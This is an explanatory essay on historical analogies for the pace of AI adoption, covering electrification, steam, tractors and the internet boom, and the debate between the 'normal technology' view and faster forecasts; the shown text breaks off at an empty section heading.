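# Historical analogies for how fast AI spreads, from the internet to the barbarian invasions of Rome, and their limits

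## What a historical analogy claims, and how the spread of a technology is described

Historical analogy is one of the main ways people forecast how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will spread through workplaces, firms and governments. They take an earlier episode, such as the electrification of factories or the growth of the internet, and infer from it what will probably happen now. Writers who cite history still disagree about much the same AI systems. Some expect the main effects to take decades, some expect them within years, and others think no earlier technology is much of a guide.

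People who disagree about how fast AI will spread sometimes cite the same history. In early 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, told an audience at Stanford's business school that he could hardly think of an industry AI would not transform "in the next several years", just as electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier (Lynch, 2017). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also cite electricity, but they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, which they call the normal technology view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that electric dynamos did almost nothing for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin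 to improve itself some time in the next two to ten years, and that limits inferred from today's systems will then stop mattering. Yet the group also appeals to history when it describes AI as apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source case (the past episode) resembles a target case (the present one) in certain known respects. The source case has another feature, so the target case has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and the premises may support it strongly, weakly or not at all.

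Ng's best-known version of the comparison is "AI is the new electricity". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, he reasoned that electricity transformed every major industry about a hundred years ago and that AI now has the power to do the same. The source case is electrification, the target case is AI, the shared feature is usefulness in almost any industry, and the inferred feature is that every industry will change. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same source and target cases and most of the same shared features, but they infer a delay of decades. Both arguments have the same form, so we can't use the form to tell which is right.

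The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a 1966 study of models and analogies in science, wrote such arguments out as a table with one column for each case. The entries fall under three terms, which the encyclopedia traces back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source case that nobody yet knows to be present or absent in the target. For electricity and AI a short version might look like this:

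| | Electrification (source case) | AI (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Useful in most industries | Useful in most industries |
| Positive analogy | Went on improving long after the first sales | Still improving |
| Negative analogy | Needed generators, wires and motors at each site | Reaches existing computers and phones as software |
| Neutral analogy | Raised productivity only after decades | Not yet known |

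A forecast always comes from the neutral row. The two positive rows together come close to economists' claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) borrow a definition on which such a technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually has wide use, many different uses and many spillover effects. Their examples include the steam engine, electricity, semiconductors and computers. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but do not qualify because they have too few uses. The industrial revolution changed the whole course of economic growth, so comparing AI to it is a bolder claim than comparing AI to electric power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that general-purpose technologies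 often raise productivity only late, after many complementary innovations. If AI is a general-purpose technology, this pattern gives some reason to expect a delay but does not establish that there will be one.

Counting rows does not help much either. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein: "has the same colour as", among swans, and "is congruent with", among line segments, have the same logical structure, but nobody concludes that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. The argument needs a connection, within the source case, between the shared features and the inferred one. Hesse required a causal connection, some observable likeness between the cases, and no known difference in anything essential. The encyclopedia finds her causal condition too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning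 because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. Still, where the cause of a historical outcome is known, an argument that leaves it out is hard to defend.

The delay in gaining from electrification has a well-developed explanation. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose analysis Narayanan and Kapoor follow, factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned the whole layout of their plants, and with it the organisation of work. The analogy supports a similar delay for AI if firms must reorganise to a similar degree before they benefit from it, but not if AI fits into existing work much as a junior colleague would. The AI Futures Project takes the latter view, and compares using AI to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. Norton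 (2011), in *Analogy*, quotes and generalises Hesse's rule that an argument from analogy is weak or invalid if the differences in the target (here, AI) tend causally to prevent the inferred feature (here, the delay). The disagreement is therefore about how organisations absorb AI today, and more evidence about electrification will not settle it.

Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He argues that whether an analogy holds depends on some particular fact about the two cases. His examples of failed analogies looked strong at the time. Physicists saw heat flow from hot bodies to cold ones, as a fluid flows, and inferred that heat was a substance that could be neither created nor destroyed. James Joule and others later showed that it converts into work. A comparison between AI and an earlier technology may likewise look sound only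 because nobody has yet found the difference that makes it fail.

Slogans that liken AI to an earlier technology leave unstated which feature the two share. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) ask whether a comparison with the printing press refers to the scale of copying, the threat to established authorities, or the speed of cultural change. They also distinguish consequences that follow from a technology's mechanism from those that depend on circumstances. Printing made thousands of identical texts possible wherever people used it, but it split the Catholic Church only with the help of vernacular translations and of princes who protected the reformers. They are writing about AI's effects on culture, and they admit that the line between the two kinds is contestable. The distinction is still useful for questions of pace, because a delay that arose from the circumstances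 of one period may not recur in another.

People use some analogies only to show that an idea deserves serious attention, and others to show that it is probable. A common guideline in the encyclopedia's list is that the weaker the conclusion, the more plausible the analogy. The claim that AI will take 40 years to pay off therefore needs much more support from the electrical precedent than the claim that it will take longer than its sellers expect.

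### From invention to diffusion

Ng's forecast, as Lynch reports it, included no measure of what counts as a transformed industry, so it is hard to judge even nine years later. An industry might have access to a powerful model, own products built on it, employ many people who use them, or work in a wholly different way. Narayanan and Kapoor name these stages separately. They define invention as developing new methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and innovation as making products from those methods. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and for disruptive technologies it may include changes to firms' structure, norms and laws.

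Jotwell, where legal scholars review new work, illustrates the sequence with a legal research tool. The table extends that example, and its last column comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the essay.

| Stage | Example from legal work | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Product | A company builds a legal research tool on the model | Studies of how much the tool helps professionals |
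| Adoption | A lawyer or a firm starts to use the tool | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Most firms use it and reorganise their work around it | Economic indicators |

People often use evidence from one row to support a claim about another. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored among the top tenth of people who sat the American bar exam. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects that the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. The score was therefore good evidence about invention but poor evidence about law firms.

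Even within the adoption row, results depend on whose decision the survey counts. A hospital that has bought no AI system may employ doctors who check their treatment plans with a chatbot every day. The AI Futures Project believes this is common. A survey of hospitals would then produce very different results from a survey of doctors, though both would be correct.

The choice of starting date causes a similar problem. Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or industry the adoption lag. But the 40 years for electricity start with the opening of a commercial power station, well after the invention of the dynamo. Comparisons of AI with the personal computer often start from the first mass-market product. AI's spread looks slow next to electricity's if we date AI from the first research on neural networks and electricity from Edison, but fast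 if we date AI from the release of the first popular chatbot.

The number of users doesn't show how much they use a technology, so the same survey can make its spread look fast or slow. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay stresses. That is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which suggests the estimate assumes that workers produce about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without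 it. These figures are more than two years old, so they can't be used to describe use today.

Hours of use are an imperfect measure too. The AI Futures Project objects that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could base a major policy decision on a single chatbot session. The objection seems right for a few very influential users, but it is weaker for productivity across a whole economy, where the gain depends on how much work the technology affects.

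### The S-curve

When researchers plot the share of adopters against time, the line often has the shape of a stretched S. Adoption is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off. The standard equation for this shape is the logistic:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F/K)

F is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption stops. The rate r is how fast adoption grows, relative to its current level, when hardly anyone has adopted yet. If r is 0.5 a year, a technology at 1% is initially growing by about half a percentage point a year, but because the growth compounds, it reaches about 1.6% after a year. The factor F speeds growth up as more people adopt, and the bracket slows it down as adoption nears the ceiling, so growth is fastest when adoption is at half the ceiling.

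In this equation, whether the spread takes years or decades depends on r. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, which is roughly 9 years if r is 0.5 and 44 years if r is 0.1.

In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic use of the curve, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in American states and districts to find out why some had adopted it so much earlier and more fully than others. He described adoption in each area with three numbers: its origin (when adoption began), slope (how fast it went) and ceiling (where it stopped). He attributed differences in origins to the time breeders needed to develop hybrids suited to an area and the time seed producers needed to enter it. Farmers in a late district may therefore have had nothing suitable to buy for years, so a late start doesn't show that they were slow to decide. Griliches (1960) reported the same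 S-shape almost everywhere for hybrid corn, and also for farm machines such as combines and corn pickers.

A curve that fits the data well does not by itself explain why adoption rises. Griliches later remarked that time in his logistic curve was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises as the years pass and the reasons have to come from elsewhere. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, offered one kind of explanation by dividing new adopters into those who respond to outside influence, such as advertising, and those who imitate earlier adopters. Outside influence starts adoption when there is nobody to copy, and imitation then produces the steep middle of the curve.

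Early in a technology's life, its ceiling is very hard to see. Suppose two technologies both have an r of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100% of potential users and the other a ceiling of 20%. When each reaches 1% adoption, they are growing at 0.495 and 0.475 percentage points a year, a gap that no ordinary survey could detect. At 10% adoption, the rates are 4.5 and 2.5. A technology can therefore spread fast at first and still have a low ceiling. Its intensity of use can also grow much more slowly than its adoption, on a curve with its own r and K.

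People who use history to forecast AI's spread take one of four broad positions. Some expect AI to spread slowly, as steam and electricity did, because organisations take decades to rebuild themselves around a new technology. Others compare it to the internet and earlier investment booms, in which use grew within years and investors often lost money before the lasting gains arrived. A third group thinks AI will avoid what delayed earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. The fourth compares AI systems to newcomers who act for themselves, like the barbarian peoples whom Rome fought, hired and settled. On this view, the pace of change depends partly on what the AI systems do.

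## The case for slow spread: electricity, steam and tractors

The fullest argument for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it will change society as other general-purpose technologies have, through a long series of human decisions. They think this will be slow even if the models keep improving quickly. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

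### Where the delays come from

Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay identify a different source of delay at each stage from invention to diffusion. The gap between capability and reliability delays the step from model to product. Software that gets a task right nine times in ten may do very well on a benchmark, but a customer still has to check every result. Early users then need time to learn what the product is good for. After that, organisations, laws and norms have to change, which nobody can bring about alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a companion to the essay, calls these collective changes by far the least certain part. Users' behaviour at least changes slowly and predictably, whereas air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise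 it.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks developers have already got what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. He gives the example of self-driving cars. Companies needed experience of real traffic to make the cars safe, but they could gather it only as fast as they could safely put cars on the road, so the process took decades.

Even where people use AI, the gain may be small. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tasks AI takes over are seldom the ones that slow down a whole process, because earlier technologies have already sped those tasks up. Suppose drafting takes a fifth of the time needed to settle a legal case, and courts, clients and opponents take up the rest. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the case still takes 82% as long as before. Even instant drafting would only cut that to 80%.

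They also argue that deployment is not the same as diffusion. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, yet almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a switch that picks the model automatically, and according to the guide itself, the use of thinking models rose dramatically. This counts partly against the argument, because the change reached everyone at once and didn't require users to learn anything new.

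Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor support this with evidence from justice and medicine. Courts and child-protection agencies use software to predict what will happen to a person or what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these tools still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to understand, and so harder to test for all the situations in which they will be used.

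Officials may have good reason to be cautious. *AI cannot predict the future*, an earlier post on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, summarises a study of eight applications that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. The researchers listed seven objections to such tools and concluded that all seven applied to all eight. They relied on published work and their own arguments, not on new trials, so the result is less decisive than it sounds.

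The medical example is a tool that Epic sells with its medical records software for the early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before a patient had received tests or treatment. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. That would let it score well on past patients' records while giving doctors little warning about new patients.

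But the sepsis tool fits poorly with the claim that safety slows adoption. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted it since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medical devices, did not have to review it first, and no formal system monitored how well it worked across sites. Outside researchers found the problem after hospitals had adopted the tool. The example does support the claim that it takes years to find out whether a medical AI system works, but that delays adoption only if a regulator, an insurer or a court makes hospitals wait for the answer.

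Doctors' own use of AI fits the safety argument better. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are two years old.

### How electricity entered the factory

None of this shows that the delay will last decades rather than, say, six or seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that it will take decades on history, mostly the electrification of factories.

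David (1990) made the story well known among economists by using it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. He compared the computer's progress with electricity's by 1900, two decades after Edison patented the light bulb. According to figures from his article cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric lighting by then, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

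*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) had already described how factories distributed power. Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and on to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. More belts ran up through holes in the floors. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Owners built factories with many floors around the central engine, according to History News Network's retelling of David's paper.

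Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill now got its power from a dam upriver, but the weaving floors worked as before.

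During the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a department that had no work, or put workshops in separate wings. A typical firm cut its coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs and was a weak reason to convert.

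The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could move through space that belts had filled, and roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting. As David describes, owners could also build new plants on a single storey, because power no longer had to pass up through the floors. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

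Devine's figures for American manufacturing put the spread of motors beside the growth of productivity:

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year after. For the 1920s alone, the table implies about 5.6% a year. Productivity growth therefore picked up only after electric motors supplied more than half of all drive capacity, 37 years after Edison first sold electric power. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) also date the acceleration to the years after the First World War. They attribute it to a new kind of factory based on electric power, which saved capital as well as labour.

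The link between the new layout and the surge is uncertain. Nobody counted how many factories gave each machine its own motor, so Devine uses engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the power companies to infer that this became the usual practice only after the war. Changes in the American labour market in the same years may account for part of the surge.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from habit, because an owner who understood electricity well might have waited as long as one who did not. Devine says that until the 1890s most manufacturers thought of electricity as merely a good way to bring power to the factory. But toolmakers were still building most machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared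 one, because each had to meet its own machine's peak load. Cheap power from outside was also slow to arrive. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and power companies supplied the larger part only by 1919. Few owners would scrap an engine and shafting that still worked, so power companies found it easier to win customers who were building new plants.

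Sellers could speed up adoption. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation free of charge. OpenAI now does something similar by sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

The economist Ajay Agrawal applies the factory story to AI. In The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, he says that the only firms to adopt AI quickly were those that could use it as a "point solution" without changing anything else. Uses that change job descriptions, flows of information or incentives are harder. A point solution is like the big motor in the Taftville basement, which was fairly easy to install and changed little about the work. On this reading, the number of firms that have adopted AI is a poor guide to when productivity will rise.

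### Steam was slow for another reason

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam power added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. It added about 0.2 points a year over the next two decades and about 0.4 between 1850 and 1870. The greatest effect came roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

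Crafts attributes much of this delay to the engines, which became cheap enough for wide use only when high-pressure designs spread in the mid-nineteenth century. The need to redesign factories can't explain the delay. Devine points out that American manufacturers who changed from water power to steam, mostly before 1870, kept their shafts and belts and did not reorganise much. They chose steam because of its direct cost and because it was available in places and seasons where water power was not.

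Citing steam and electricity as examples of one slow pattern therefore combines different causes. If AI resembles electricity, firms will have to reorganise before they gain much from it, and better models may not shorten the wait. Better and cheaper models could shorten it a great deal if AI is more like steam.

### The tractor and the case for waiting

Economists have examined this question most closely for the farm tractor. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Researchers long thought that farmers had been too slow to change. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers adopted tractors more slowly in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had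 not.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the farmers were right to wait. They built a model in which farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. These imaginary farmers have no habits to overcome and nothing to learn, and they can rent any machine they want. In simplified form, their choice between tractors and horses follows the rule

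T/H = A(c_H/c_T)^σ

T and H are the amounts of work that tractors and horses do. c_T and c_H are the costs of a unit of that work, including the driver's wages. A is a constant, and σ measures how readily farmers replace one kind of work with the other. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate σ at about 5.5, which is high. If horse work becomes 10% more expensive relative to tractor work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by more than two-thirds. Gradual changes in cost can therefore produce the steep middle of an S-curve even if no farmer imitates another.

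Improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages altered the cost of tractors relative to horses. Manuelli and Seshadri's index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 while the average price rose only modestly, so farmers got much more machine for their money. Wages mattered because horses needed more labour than tractors did. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. It therefore made sense to keep horses during the Depression, but rising wages made them costly in the 1940s, when tractors began to spread faster.

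When Manuelli and Seshadri put the recorded prices, wages and quality into their model, the model produced a curve close to the real one. When they held wages at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they instead held quality at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the parameters to match the number of tractors, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from the same record of tractors and horses. In the model, farmers also give up horses after 1940 much faster than they really did. Nor does the model explain why tractors improved slowly. It shows that sensible waiting could have produced the whole delay, but it does not rule out that habit and lack of credit contributed.

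Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* also supports the emphasis on quality, but focuses on the range of jobs tractors could do. Early tractors spread rapidly in the few jobs they could do, but slowly across farming as a whole because those jobs were so few. Most models built before the early 1930s had wheels at a fixed spacing, which made them hard to use between rows of growing crops. In the logistic equation, the rate r was high early on, but the ceiling K stayed low until engineers made tractors able to do more jobs.

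The tractor's history weakens the claim that habit holds back useful technologies for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on habit alone, and a hospital waiting for a more reliable model is somewhat like a farmer waiting for a better tractor. But they also argue that improvements in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, and in Manuelli and Seshadri's account better tractors overcame a large part of those barriers. If AI follows the same pattern, how fast it spreads will depend on how fast it improves and on the wages of the people whose work it could do. Tractor quality took about 35 years to double. A technology that improved much faster should spread faster, unless something else slowed it.

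Long delays are common whatever their cause. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Arnulf Grübler's survey of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level of use. That corresponds to an r of between 0.29 and 0.15 a year. Steam locomotives took 54 years, while hybrid corn took between 4 and 12. All these figures leave out the time before a technology reaches 10%, which for electric motors in factories was well over a decade. They are a reason to start by expecting AI to take decades to spread, but they vary too much to support any particular number.

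### Diffusion and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that countries able to buy the same machines at similar prices can still benefit from them at different times. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as *AI adoption at scale is hard* summarises it, he argues that a country's lead depends less on making breakthroughs than on its capacity to absorb new technology and use it at scale. One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States had a broader base of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new manufacturing methods into many industries.

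Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge Ding's influence and give governments similar advice: promote diffusion more than innovation, for example by paying for training, open data and energy supplies. If governments can shorten the delay this way, then the 40 years for electricity depended partly on American schools, power companies and capital markets. The same technology could have a different delay in another country, or in the same country a century later.

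### Could the view turn out to be wrong?

Critics complain that the normal technology view fits any outcome and gives no dates. Members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI far surpassing human abilities within a few years, have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and criticized them for offering no scenarios. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, makes a related objection. Its author understands the view to allow for systems, within a few decades, that could replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for such a future. It is hard to say what would not count as normal if that future does.

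Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that the core of their thesis is a causal framework, not a set of specific forecasts. A long chain of causes connects better AI to effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological, but they state it because people who expect imminent superintelligence reject it. They refuse to describe 2045 because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures. They suggest that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to imagine what an industrial world might be like, but futile to try to predict computers.

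This answers the charge of evasion fairly well, but it doesn't support the timetable. The weak claim doesn't imply that AI will take decades to spread, because a process with many steps can still be quick if each step is quick. The estimate of decades comes from history, above all from electricity, so a reader can accept the whole framework and still expect AI to transform most industries in ten years.

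The view makes some testable predictions. When people from the AI Futures Project asked about 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. Narayanan's slides give the timescale as "over decades", which would be wrong if AI had transformed most of the economy by the early 2030s. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, but showing only that AI changes more opinions than human experts do would not settle the one about persuasion.

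However, neither prediction is about how fast AI spreads. Firms could take 30 years to reorganise even if AI beat every human forecaster, and AI could spread through offices in five years even if it failed at both tasks.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They called this strange, because their argument never depended on AI progress stopping, and said that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That is reasonable if the obstacles to AI's spread lie outside the technology. But the histories of steam and the tractor suggest that some obstacles lie in the technology itself, in which case news about models is relevant to how fast AI will spread.

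They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better versions of themselves. Even then, they expect outside bottlenecks to remain, though the AI Futures Project disputes this. They have promised a fuller analysis of how fast AI spreads and a book due out in 2027. They also plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to give early warning when such systems have the abilities needed for large effects.

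A test of how AI spreads would have to look at productivity and at how firms organise their work. In American factories, growth in output per hour more than doubled after 1919, once many owners had changed their layouts. If AI brought a similar jump across many industries within a few years, in firms that had not reorganised, that would be far more direct evidence against the comparison with electricity than a contest over election forecasts.

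## The case for a familiar wave: the internet and earlier booms

Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity, but half of American adults were using the internet within about five years of its opening to commerce. Some people therefore expect AI to follow the internet's course. In the fullest version of this view, people adopt AI quickly, investors pay for far more capacity than customers need, and share prices crash. Use keeps growing after the crash, and AI eventually changes some industries deeply and others only a little.

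Most writers who make the comparison defend only part of this sequence. The columnist Parmy Olson prefers the internet to the steam engine as a precedent because the internet evolved rapidly and became part of everyday life. She also thinks it caused similar problems with privacy, misinformation and the power of a few companies. Unlike Olson, the British politician Chi Onwurah (2026) warns of a crash in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*. Jeff Bezos, who led Amazon through the dot-com crash, called AI an "industrial bubble" in October 2025 but said its inventions would still benefit society. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) places AI fourth in a series of computing revolutions, after the personal computer, the internet and mobile networks. He argues that in each one, ordinary people gained access quickly while a few large companies kept control of production.

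Olson overstates how much slower steam was. She writes that it needed another 150 years after James Watt's improvements to become common in manufacturing and on railways, but Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, some 80 years after Watt's patent. She also measures AI's spread from about two decades ago, when machine learning reached shops and social media, but steam's from the first commercial engine.

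### How the internet spread

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. ARPANET linked its first computers in 1969 and in 1983 adopted the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. The National Science Foundation then built a faster network for universities but barred most commercial traffic from it. Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the physics laboratory CERN, released the World Wide Web to the public in 1991, and the Mosaic browser made it easy to use from 1993. In April 1995 the foundation shut down its main network and left the traffic to commercial carriers. Netscape, which made a rival browser, sold shares to the public that August, and their price more than doubled on the first day.

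The internet was therefore quick only if we start counting in the 1990s. By 1995 it had already spent 26 years as a tool for researchers. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, give roughly these figures for what happened next:

| Year | American adults online | World population online |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | under 1% |
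| 2000 | 52% | 7% |
| 2005 | 68% | 16% |
| 2010 | 76% | 29% |
| 2019 | 90% | 54% |

About three-quarters of the world's population was online in 2025, 30 years after the internet opened to commerce. The claim that "the internet took years" is true only of its spread to the first half of the US population.

The early American figures would also have misled a forecaster in 2000. Fitting the logistic equation to the shares online in 1995 and 2000, with a correct guess of about 95% for the ceiling, gives an r of 0.39 a year and predicts 85% online by 2005 and 93% by 2010. The real shares were 68% and 76%. The equation uses the same r for everybody, but the people still offline in 2000 were on average older and poorer than those already online.

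Being online also meant something different in each decade. In 2000 only about 3% of American adults had broadband at home, and most others who connected from home used slow dial-up modems. By 2010 about two-thirds had broadband. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019. Intensity of use grew much more slowly than adoption. According to the US Census Bureau, online sales made up about 1% of retail sales in 2000, when half of adults were online, and about 16% in 2025.

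More people went online even after the crash, so investors' losses showed very little about how fast the internet was spreading. *Größer als der 70er-Ölboom* (2026), a German market report, notes that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not regain its peak until 2015. Yet the share of American adults online rose from 52% in 2000 to 61% in 2003.

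### Traffic forecasts and the fibre glut

In the late 1990s, telecoms executives, journalists and the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year and nearly two-thousandfold in three. If it doubled once a year instead, it would grow eightfold in three years, and a company that had planned its network around the faster rate would have built about 250 times as much capacity as it needed.

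Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, checked the claim in their 1998 paper *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. They estimated traffic from network capacity and from what carriers disclosed about usage. They found that it had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, as the web spread and commercial carriers took over, but only about once a year before and after. People kept quoting the 100-day figure after it had stopped being true. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest networks, was a main source of the claim and benefited from it because it made the company's expansion look necessary.

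Carriers laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans to meet expected demand. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of existing cables. By 2002, only a few per cent of American long-distance fibre was in use, according to industry estimates.

Onwurah worked as an engineer for one of the equipment makers. Her employer told investors that in a gold rush the safe business is selling shovels, meaning that the companies building the infrastructure would do well even if most internet companies failed. The company failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, and the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their stock market value.

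She blames debt, especially vendor financing, in which suppliers help customers pay for their products. If an equipment maker lends a carrier $100 million and the carrier spends it on the maker's equipment, the maker reports $100 million in sales. But the carrier can repay the loan only if it finds enough customers. When the carriers failed, their suppliers lost future orders and the loans they had made to win earlier ones.

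Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, says in NDTV Profit's *At 3.6% Of US GDP, The AI Boom Is Bigger Than Dotcom* that the dotcom boom involved no huge capital spending and that only shareholders lost money. This fairly describes companies that sold pet food or greeting cards through a website, but not the telecom carriers, which borrowed heavily and defaulted on large debts. AI companies that build data centres are more like the carriers than the websites.

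After the fibre's owners failed, new companies bought the cables and networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and the cheap capacity helped online video and cloud computing grow in the years that followed. Much of the hope that an AI crash would do little lasting harm relies on this precedent.

### Forecasts that failed in both directions

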